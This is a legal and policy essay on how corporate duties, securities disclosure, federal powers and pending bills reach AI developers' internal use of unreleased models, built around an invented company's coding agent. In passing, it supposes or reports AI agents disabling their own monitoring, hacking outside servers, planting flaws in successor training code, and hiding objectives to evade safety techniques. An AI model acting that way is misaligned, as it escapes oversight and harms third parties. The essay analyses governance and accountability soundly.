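Delaware's oversight duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused its employees of paying doctors for referrals. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about such problems reaches them. It also called a claim that directors breached this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win.

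The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can breach it in two ways:

- They completely fail to set up any system for reporting or control.
- They set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, so that they never learn of problems that need their attention.

In both cases the shareholder must prove bad faith, which roughly means that the directors knew they were not doing their job, rather than just carelessness. Most company charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Delaware doesn't allow that protection for disloyalty, which under *Stone* includes a bad-faith failure of oversight.

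The directors in *Stone* won. Their bank had paid $50 million after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions, but the board had funded a compliance programme and received regular reports on it. The law firm Morris James' *Supreme Court Interprets The "Duty" To Act In Good Faith* concludes that a complaint that alleges no "red flags" (warnings of wrongdoing) has a good chance of being dismissed.

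Shareholders were more successful in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The Delaware Supreme Court noted that the board had no committee on food safety, no rule requiring managers to report on it, and no schedule for discussing it. Managers had received warnings, but the minutes did not show that any of them reached the directors. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold little except ice cream, so it let the claim continue.

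The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. According to The D&O Diary (2021), a blog on directors' liability, the court found the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, and that it then ignored warnings until a second crash in March 2019. The case settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reports.

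Officers have a similar duty. In January 2023, the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a claim against McDonald's head of human resources over sexual harassment at the company. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023), the court said he had to make a good-faith effort to gather the information his job required, report to the chief executive and the board, and not "consciously ignore red flags". Five weeks later, the court dismissed the claim against the directors, who had also seen warnings but had responded to them (Goodwin, 2023).

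In these rulings, the courts assumed that the shareholders' allegations were true and decided only whether the cases could go ahead, not whether any director or officer was liable.

### Why a specific law matters

Directors have wide discretion over how much business risk to take, but they may not break the law. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim over Citigroup's multibillion-dollar losses on subprime mortgages because it did not want to second-guess business decisions. That reasoning doesn't protect directors who knowingly let their company break a statute, and their knowledge is also good evidence of bad faith.

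*Board Oversight of Privacy and Cybersecurity Risk* (Haas, Sotto and colleagues, 2020) argued that *Marchand* had implications for boards' oversight of data security. The Court of Chancery considered the question in 2022, in a suit brought by SolarWinds shareholders after hackers put malicious code into the company's software updates. The shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The court accepted that cybersecurity could be mission critical but dismissed the claim, partly because the shareholders had not identified a law that the company had broken.

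SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers internal use, so a shareholder can now point to a specific legal duty. A few years ago, directors of an AI company could have answered that no such duty existed.

Directors also can't excuse a failure of oversight by saying that the system was never on sale. Clovis Oncology had no drugs on the market when its managers allegedly exaggerated how well its main experimental drug was working, in breach of the clinical trial's rules. In 2019 the Court of Chancery allowed a claim that the directors had ignored warnings about this to proceed. Although the drug was still in testing, the company's future and its chance of regulatory approval depended on it.

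### A board that receives no reports

Suppose the invented company's directors have never received a report on the agent. Their meetings cover revenue, hiring and the launch of the next model, and the minutes do not mention internal use. A shareholder would argue that this board, like Blue Bell's, has no committee or schedule for reviewing safety and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad news.

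Directors would struggle to argue that the agent is only a tool, while food safety was central to Blue Bell, if the agent writes the training code for the company's next main product. Fortune (2026) reported that by June Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and the board of a company like that could hardly call internal use a side issue.

They might also point to managers' general reports on operations, or to the company's quarterly summaries to California. *Marchand* is precedent against both arguments. Blue Bell's managers regularly discussed operations with the board, and regulators inspected its factories, but neither fact showed that the directors themselves were monitoring food safety.

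The directors' best defence may come from SB 53's requirement that officers and directors receive employees' reports every quarter. If the company complies, the board has at least one source of warnings, and the shareholder will find it harder to prove a complete failure of oversight. But if an engineer's warning about the agent reaches the directors this way and they knowingly do nothing, they may still have breached their duty.

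Boards can defeat most of these claims with little effort. In 2015 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against General Motors' directors over defects that had killed customers, because the company had a system for reporting risks and the shareholders' real complaint was that it should have been better. A short quarterly report on the agent would therefore give the hypothetical company's directors a good deal of protection. If they learn from it that the agent has wide permissions and few safeguards, and decide to accept the risk, a court will probably treat that as a business decision unless they knew the decision broke a law.

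Oversight claims also face practical obstacles. The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder sues on its behalf and any damages go to the company. The company's loss must be large enough to justify the cost of the case. A $5 million loss from a break-in might not be, but a $60 million EU fine might. The shareholder must usually also show that at least half of the board could not decide impartially whether to sue. This may be easier when the board is made up of founders, early investors and their friends. In *Marchand*, the court doubted the impartiality of a director who had spent 28 years at Blue Bell and owed his career largely to the family that ran it.

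To find evidence, shareholders can ask to inspect company records. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. That makes it harder to find out what engineers knew, but the minutes may be enough to support a complaint that the board heard nothing.

The head of research could face greater liability than the directors. Under the McDonald's ruling, an officer who sees an AI agent switch off its own monitoring and doesn't report it may be personally liable, even if the board never asked about it.

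### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters commit them to a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, the company's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

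In a Delaware public benefit corporation, the directors' balancing duty extends to anyone an internal system might harm. It is therefore wider than the ordinary oversight duty, and it lets directors restrict a profitable internal system to protect outsiders, but it rarely requires them to. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, a decision satisfies the duty if the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, and if a person of sound judgment could approve it. A board could decide to run an agent with few safeguards as long as it had seriously considered the danger.

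Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Under section 367, they must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. When investors valued Anthropic at almost $1 trillion in June, a 2% stake was worth nearly $20 billion. Since it listed its shares in November, $2 million has been enough, so many more investors can now bring a claim. They would still struggle to win damages, because a failure to balance does not count as bad faith unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

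A hospital patient injured by the agent could not sue the directors for getting the balance wrong and would need a tort claim instead. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them. Without that limit, almost anyone could challenge almost any decision. But the result is odd, because only people with a financial interest in one side of the balance can enforce it.

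Anthropic has added its own safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of the board. The trust could choose directors who ask hard questions about internal use, but it does not run the company's safety reviews. Mowshowitz (2026) describes it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* as a body for good governance, not AI safety, and thinks the founders and employees together could overrule it. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so ordinary shareholders can't outvote them.

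### The conditions on OpenAI

Because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, public officials had a say in its October 2025 restructuring. State attorneys general supervise charitable assets on the public's behalf, and those of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the plan if OpenAI met certain conditions.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps OpenAI's nonprofit in control of the new public benefit corporation, with the sole power to appoint its directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has what the memorandum calls an effective approval right over the company's actions in this area. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all board meetings.

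Delaware's conditions overlap with these. They require that at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, not serve on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI must also tell Delaware in advance about significant changes in governance. The attorneys general have reserved the right to go to court if a dispute arises, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

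The California memorandum does not mention internal use, so the committee's power over it depends on two phrases. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment". Even if deployment means only release to customers, a model that writes training code is helping to develop another model, so the committee can probably review how staff use it. The committee can also order the company to reduce a risk, through measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model. OpenAI could argue that halting a release is the strongest measure available, so the committee can't shut down a system staff already use. The committee could reply that it has approval rights over safety generally, and that stopping a public launch would achieve little if the same model could run inside the company with fewer safeguards. The committee probably has the better argument on requiring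 safeguards for internal use, but its power to stop that use altogether is less certain.

The committee's known record concerns delays to models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, quotes trial testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice formally requested a delay and had often asked for more data before a final review. The group treats this as limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had been more sceptical, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony answers part of that criticism but does not show whether the committee has ever restricted internal use.

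The conditions bind only OpenAI. The invented company has no nonprofit parent, so no attorney general could demand similar conditions from it on this basis.

### What a listed company must disclose

US securities law lets a company take almost any lawful risk as long as it tells investors about it. A company selling shares to the public must describe the main risks in the "risk factors" section of its registration statement, and then update its disclosures in annual and quarterly reports.

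The test for disclosure is whether a fact is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter. Even a small chance that an AI agent used internally causes a disaster could be material, because the disaster might ruin the company.

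Some incidents need a faster report. Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule defines an incident as an unauthorised event that endangers the company's own systems or the information on them. That definition fits internal AI badly:

- If the invented company were listed and its agent disabled the company's own security monitoring, it might have to report the event.
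- If the agent broke into someone else's servers and left its developer's systems unharmed, the rule would probably not apply.
- A $5 million loss is 0.25% of the company's revenue, so it might not be material anyway, unless it showed that the company could not control its main research tool.

Investors can sue over misleading statements. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who bought shares issued under a registration statement recover losses if the statement contained a material falsehood or left out something needed to make it accurate. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. For later statements, investors usually rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which requires intent or something close to recklessness. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this rule prohibits half-truths but not pure silence. A listed company that says nothing about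 an internal model is therefore safer under Rule 10b-5 than one that falsely says its internal models are under control.

A warning that something could happen can be a half-truth if it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, because after discovering a privacy failure in its Google+ social network, the company had continued to describe such failures as something that could happen.

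### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft filing in June 2026, published its registration statement on 26 October and sold its shares in November. About 94 of the statement's roughly 300 pages are about risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

In a passage directly about internal use, Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warned that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work, introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or into the training of future models, or leave models "operating outside of our intended controls". This resembles the danger in the invented case, where an agent could leave a flaw in its successor's training code. Anthropic added that models had become better at getting around some safety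 techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline.

As Mowshowitz reads the filing, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing to sound like a normal company. If he is right about the plan, the filing may also matter for the oversight duty, because Anthropic's directors could not easily tell a Delaware judge that internal AI research was not mission critical after telling investors that the business depended on it.

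Investors learned from these general disclosures that internal use is risky, but not what a particular unreleased model can do or which permissions it has. If a model had already escaped Anthropic's controls in a way that mattered to investors, a warning that this "could" happen might be misleading, as in the Alphabet case. Anthropic would have a good defence if it had disclosed the event prominently elsewhere.

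The disclosures, too, are for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic's filing includes little about risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. The omission does not breach securities law, which is about how a risk could affect the value of the shares. A risk to outsiders counts when it could lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

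A private company must disclose much less. It files no public risk factors, annual reports or incident reports, and its investors get whatever information they negotiate for. Rule 10b-5, the rule against fraud, still covers private share sales. In 2018, the SEC charged the founder of Theranos, a private company, with deceiving investors about its blood tests. If the invented company told a venture fund that engineers reviewed all the agent's code when they reviewed almost none of it, the fund could sue. The public might never find out that the agent existed. A developer with rich private backers and no plan to sell its model could stay private for years.

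### The rules companies set for themselves

Developers have also adopted internal rules that go further than the law clearly requires. OpenAI developed some of its rules in response to its own mistakes. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model that could work on its own for long periods, then suspended access because the model failed in ways that testing had not revealed. OpenAI restored limited use after writing new tests, adding monitoring of the model's whole course of action and giving users more control.

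In August OpenAI went further and paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning (training by reward) run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, turned this approach into a procedure. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The company also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. For the invented company, a rule like this would fix the date when testing ends and internal deployment begins, which is often unclear under the EU AI Act and SB 53. It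 would also create documents the board could request. But the company wrote the rule and can change it, and a review doesn't help much if the people who want to use the model also decide whether it passes.

### When breaking a promise becomes unlawful

A company does not usually break the law just by abandoning a published policy. Whether it does depends on where the promise appears, how specific it is and whether anyone could have been misled. These factors would matter if, for example, the invented company had promised that an engineer would review every change the agent makes to training code, and then stopped the reviews.

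| Where the promise appears | Is it unlawful to stop the reviews? |
|---|---|
| In the framework that SB 53 requires | Yes, even if the broken promise misled nobody |
| In a voluntary policy that the company openly withdraws first | Generally not |
| In a voluntary policy that stays online as a description of current practice | Possibly, under SB 53's ban on false statements or consumer-protection law |
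| In a prospectus, as current practice, after the reviews have stopped | Probably, if the fact is material to investors |
| In a contract with a customer | Yes, and the customer can sue for breach |

Vague promises carry less legal risk for a company than specific factual statements. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by publishing an ethics code that its chief executive then broke. The court reasoned that the code set out aspirations and did not guarantee that everyone would follow it. A promise to "take safety seriously" would probably be treated the same way. A statement that engineers review every change is riskier because it is a factual claim that someone can check.

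A promise about the future is not a lie if the company meant to keep it when it was made and later changed its mind. The promise is misleading if the company never intended to carry out the reviews, or if the company keeps repeating it after the reviews have stopped.

The law treats voluntary safety policies differently from the frameworks it requires, which gives companies a reason to keep the two separate. Anthropic has had a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and added a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the new laws, and kept its older Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Separate documents make it easier to see which promises a state can enforce. They also let a company put its more ambitious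 promises about internal use in the voluntary document, where it can drop them with less legal risk.

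## Identifying federal powers and bills that could reach unreleased systems

No federal statute deals specifically with how a developer uses its own models. But the US government has older powers, written for wartime production, foreign sanctions and consumer fraud, and some of them apply without any sale or release. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) examined whether the government could use such powers to track and license the creation of frontier models. They concluded that it could not, because a full licensing system would need new legislation, but they ranked five powers as promising for parts of the task: the Defense Production Act, export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, conditions on federal funding, and the consumer-protection powers of the Federal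 Trade Commission (FTC).

### The power to demand information

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the President could direct industry towards national defence. It has since widened the meaning of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Section 705 lets the President obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and allows inspections and sworn testimony. The Commerce Department exercises this power on the President's behalf, mostly through one-off surveys of defence-related industries. It last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

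Section 705 suits internal deployment well because it covers what a company knows, whether or not the company has released anything. Commerce could order the hypothetical company to report what its agent can change without approval, and could inspect its California offices to verify the report. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. But section 705 only lets Commerce gather information, so Commerce could not use it to make the company restrict the agent.

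Section 705 is also temporary. In 2019, Congress renewed it until September 2025, so a lawyer would first have to check whether a later extension is in force.

### The Biden reporting duty

President Biden used the Act for AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order did not name section 705, but Bullock and colleagues infer it from the wording and from the Commerce Secretary's description of the duty as a survey under the Act. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or intending to, had to keep the government informed about:

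- their training activities, and how they protected them
- who held the model's weights, and how they were secured
- how the model performed in red-teaming, which means tests by people trying to make it misbehave.

Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California later adopted. Intending to develop such a model was enough to trigger the duty, so the hypothetical company would have had to report its agent before training began, even though it never planned to release the agent.

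The order did not specifically require companies to report how their own staff used a model. The government would have learned that the agent existed and how it had performed in tests, but not necessarily that it was writing its successor's training code. Commerce could have asked about this use, since writing the code is part of developing the next model.

By 29 January 2024, Commerce was requiring reports, but it published almost nothing about them. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the reporting duty ended with the order.

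Opponents had argued that the Act is for increasing production, not restricting it, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both arguments weak, because safety testing is a normal part of producing a sophisticated product and Section 705 does not require an emergency. They were more concerned that the duty had no end date, since earlier surveys had recorded an industry at one moment. No court is known to have ruled on the question before the order ended. Another president could restore the duty with a new order but would face the same objections.

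### Contracts, chips and agreements between competitors

Under Title I of the Act, the President can require companies to prioritize certain contracts and can allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, the government could reserve scarce chips for developers that meet safety conditions, or order a developer to do other work before training a dangerous model. Either step could slow an internal system, which needs chips to run. Bullock and colleagues say this would be more aggressive than any previous use of Title I. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the pandemic the government used the contract power to increase production of masks and ventilators.

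Section 708 lets competitors make voluntary agreements if the President approves, and gives them a defence against antitrust lawsuits. Developers could use it to agree on common limits on internal use or on a joint pause in training, but it does not require them to.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the main legal basis for American sanctions. It lets the President investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The President must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad.

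Biden's 2023 order also used this Act, relying on an emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. In January 2024 Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who might be training a powerful model. The proposal would not have covered the invented company because it is American.

The Act is a poor tool for controlling internal use because it requires a foreign connection. The President might be able to stop the company from sharing its agent with the Dublin team or with foreign nationals in California, but he could not easily describe an agent built in California and used by Americans as a foreign threat. The Act also exempts "information" and "informational materials", and Bullock and colleagues consider it unclear whether that exemption covers sending a model's weights abroad.

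### Funding, consumer protection and shutdown

The government can attach conditions to its contracts and perhaps its grants. If the invented company wanted to sell its next model to a federal agency, the contract could require it to disclose how it used the agent to build that model. A developer with enough private customers could give up the sale rather than accept the terms.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include false public statements about internal safeguards. It can also order companies to file reports for an industry study without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it used that power to question Anthropic, OpenAI and three larger technology companies about their partnerships. It could use the same power to ask how developers use unreleased models. Bullock and colleagues think the FTC might help track AI development but is unlikely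 to license it.

The paper places section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 in its less promising group, although the section comes closest to a power to switch off an internal system. In a national emergency, it lets the President close or seize certain electronic devices, which might include servers. The paper describes the President as unlikely to use it to switch off an internal system.

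| Power | What it depends on | What it could do about the invented agent |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | The government's need for information | Require reports and inspections, if the section is in force |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | A national defence purpose | In theory, redirect the company's chips or staff |
| Export controls | A transfer to a foreign place or person | Restrict some access by Dublin and foreign staff |
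| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency and a foreign connection | Possibly restrict the same people's access |
| Funding conditions | The company wanting federal money | Require disclosure or safeguards by contract |
| FTC powers | An industry study, or an unfair or deceptive practice | Require a report, or penalise false claims |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | A national emergency | Possibly shut down servers |

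Of these powers, the government has used only export controls to make a company withdraw a model, in June 2026.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before it imposed those controls, the Trump administration had chosen a voluntary approach. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. Under section 3, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which of these models are "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. They may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

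The order therefore allows the government to see some models before release, but it does not regulate how developers use them before then. The 30 days count back from a planned release, and the invented company has no release planned for its agent. The company could still volunteer the agent. Officials would then test whether it can hack, but they would learn little about its permissions or how often an engineer reviews its code. An agent that was excellent at AI research but poor at hacking might not qualify.

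Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. The list omits internal use, but the omission gives the government no power over it, because the scheme is voluntary and has no requirements that could extend to internal use. The disclaimer also gives developers little protection. It limits only section 3, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers alone, so Commerce could still send its June letter to Anthropic.

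Section 4 is more relevant to internal use. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". That wording does not distinguish between released and unreleased models. But Section 4 does not change the underlying crimes, so intent would still be difficult to prove.

The agencies had until Saturday 1 August to produce the tests and the voluntary framework. There was no public announcement that day, and Spencer Fane counts the deadline as missed. On Monday 3 August, the White House said the framework was finished, and *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the deadline had been met. Both accounts can be right if officials finished the framework on time but announced it two days late. An official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was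 finished but would not describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the White House framework for testing AI models, according to Constantin. The tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer other than those three companies would have had to ask the government whether the framework addresses internal use.

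### The September accord and the task force

The administration's later work comes closer to covering internal use. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking. They also accepted outside audits and reviews by an independent board committee. As Duball describes them, none of these promises depends on a release, and the hacks that prompted the accord involved models that a developer was testing internally. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it.

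Trump then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should deal with the technology. At its first meeting, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), but it commissioned a report from the President's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability".

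The task force is also planning a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, so its leaders' interest evidently extends beyond released products. They warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they have not identified a law that would let them punish it.

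*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the White House published on 3 December for carrying out the accord. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The invented company did not sign the accord, so it has made none of these commitments.

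An October proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, addresses internal use directly. The group wants developers to tell the government how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The invented company's agent would be an obvious example of such use.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

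Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced this bill in September 2025. It would set up a Department of Energy programme to test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations for dangers such as loss of control. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying with the programme. The bill defines deploying as releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not stop the invented company's staff from using the agent. If the Dublin team worked for a separate subsidiary, someone could argue that the agent had left the developer's custody, but the company would have a good answer if it kept the weights on its own servers.

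The bill's other duties reach further than its ban because they depend on developing a system, not on deploying it. Every developer of an advanced system would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. The bill's limit to systems meant for use in interstate or foreign commerce might give the company an objection, but it would find it hard to argue that the limit excludes an agent that helps build a product for sale and has users in Ireland.

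The minimum fine for either refusing to take part or deploying unlawfully would be $1 million a day. Over a year, that would come to about 18% of the invented company's revenue. The company could therefore keep using the agent but would have to let the government examine it.

Neither chamber is known to have voted on the bill. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

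### The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of this bill on 4 June 2026. Spencer Fane describes its main features as transparency reports from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, independent verification, whistleblower protection and a three-year override of state frontier AI safety laws. The state laws use the same revenue threshold. Neither that summary nor the shorter one by the Congressional Research Service mentions internal use, so a lawyer would have to check the draft to see what triggers each duty. If a report is due only when a developer releases a model, the company would not have to file one for its agent. Verification would help only if the verifier could examine how the company uses its unreleased models as well as what it publishes about its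 released ones.

The override makes those details more important. If the federal law replaced the states' internal-use duties with ones that began at release, the invented company would have fewer obligations for its agent than it has now. A three-year override that began in 2027 could also block the first Illinois audits, due from 2028. But if federal verification covered internal use, the whole country would gain a check that California and New York don't yet have.

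The text was still a discussion draft on 9 July, so no member had formally introduced it. At the end of September, Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation and that Trump still opposed a federal law. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier House task force's AI proposals obsolete and that agreement was "elusive".

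## Finding what no law catches: the gaps reviews identified and the repairs proposed

Two reviews have compared how a range of AI laws treat internal deployment. Stix and colleagues were fairly hopeful in April 2025, finding that many laws and bills defined deployment broadly enough to include a developer's own use. Kwon and Casper were more worried in January 2026, when they found three gaps in the main laws on frontier AI. The reviews differ partly because they cover different laws, and much of the wording that gave Stix and colleagues hope never became law.

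### Laws that define deployment as use

Stix and colleagues examined how more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the EU defined "deploy" and "deployer". Several explicitly mentioned internal use. One Senate bill, the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, included in its definition of a deployer anyone who "uses or operates" an AI system "for internal use". Two other Senate bills and a Vermont bill had similar wording.

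Other laws defined deploying simply as using. In Colorado's AI Act of 2024, to deploy means to "use a high-risk artificial intelligence system", and the definition does not require the user to be outside the company that built it. In a Texas bill, it means to "put into effect or commercialize", and Stix and colleagues took the word "or" to mean that a company can deploy a system without selling it. They claimed that courts could read the laws this way, but did not argue that courts should.

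Little of this wording would help a regulator today. The three Senate bills lapsed in January 2025, when that Congress ended. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar state bill in March 2025. The Texas bill became law that June and took effect on 1 January 2026, but legislators had dropped the definition of "deploy". The final law mainly bans developing or deploying AI for particular harmful purposes, such as encouraging people to hurt themselves, so it hardly applies to an agent that writes training code.

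Colorado postponed its law to 30 June 2026. The state's attorney general then promised not to enforce it or start making rules until the 2026 legislative session ended, according to the legal news page *ai transparency disclosure*. The legislature may have changed the law in that session, so the Colorado definition is worth checking before relying on it.

Even the original Colorado law would have done little about the invented company's agent. It covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and its main aim was to prevent discrimination. Stix and colleagues give an example of how such a law could apply inside a developer. Under a Washington state bill, a company that used AI to allocate tasks among its research engineers could have counted as a deployer and been barred from letting the system discriminate against some of them. That duty would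 not stop the same system from breaking into a hospital's network, so a broad definition of deployment helps only if the law's duties address the harm in question.

California, New York and Illinois have since taken a different approach, defining "deploy" narrowly as giving a third party access and adding separate duties for internal use. A lawyer therefore can't assume that "deploy" means the same thing in two AI laws, even within one country.

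### Assessments that go out of date

Kwon and Casper looked for the same three gaps in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is still a bill. One gap is unclear scope. For example, it is uncertain whether the AI Act covers internal models and what "extensively" means in the state laws. The other two gaps would remain even if every law clearly covered internal use.

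One of these gaps arises because most product rules assume that a company finishes a version, assesses it and then sells it for a while without changing it much. Customers encourage this because they don't want a product they depend on to keep changing. A company's own staff can tolerate more change, so nothing forces the company to keep an internal system stable.

Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January. In February, engineers fine-tune it every day, connect it to new tools and build it into more of their work. By March the system may be able to do much more than it could in January. If the company judged each change to be minor, it may not have had to tell anyone.

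For example, suppose the invented company's safety framework requires a new assessment whenever a change improves the agent's score on a coding test by more than 5%, and each working day's changes improve the score by 0.5%. No single change comes close to the limit, but after 40 working days the score has risen by about 22% (1.005^40 ≈ 1.22). If the company instead compared each version with the last one it had assessed, the improvement would pass the 5% limit on the tenth day.

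SB 53 doesn't require the better method. A framework must explain how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, but the company chooses how to decide. The EU Code is stricter because it links reassessment to changes in what a model can do, and gives examples such as access to more tools. But the provider still judges whether it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the changes have undermined its earlier case for safety.

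An internal system can also split into different versions. If one team connects its copy of the agent to the company's servers and another trains its copy on private code, the January assessment will not accurately describe either copy.

It is hard to know how serious this gap is. Kwon and Casper give no figures on how often internal systems change. They infer continuous change from the lack of pressure to keep the systems stable. Anthropic gave its staff Claude Opus 4.6 as a series of snapshots, and a company could assess each snapshot before giving it to staff. California also requires a summary of internal-use assessments about every three months, which should limit the delay. But a company can give a system new permissions without making a new snapshot, and a new summary may be based on an old assessment.

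Delaney and colleagues suggest that a developer write a new risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, rather than on a fixed schedule. The report would argue that the model is safe to use. To keep the work manageable, it could generally cover only the most capable or riskiest internal model. The company would still decide what "substantially" means, so the rule would work best with a fixed point of comparison, as in the example above.

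### Systems that regulators don't know about

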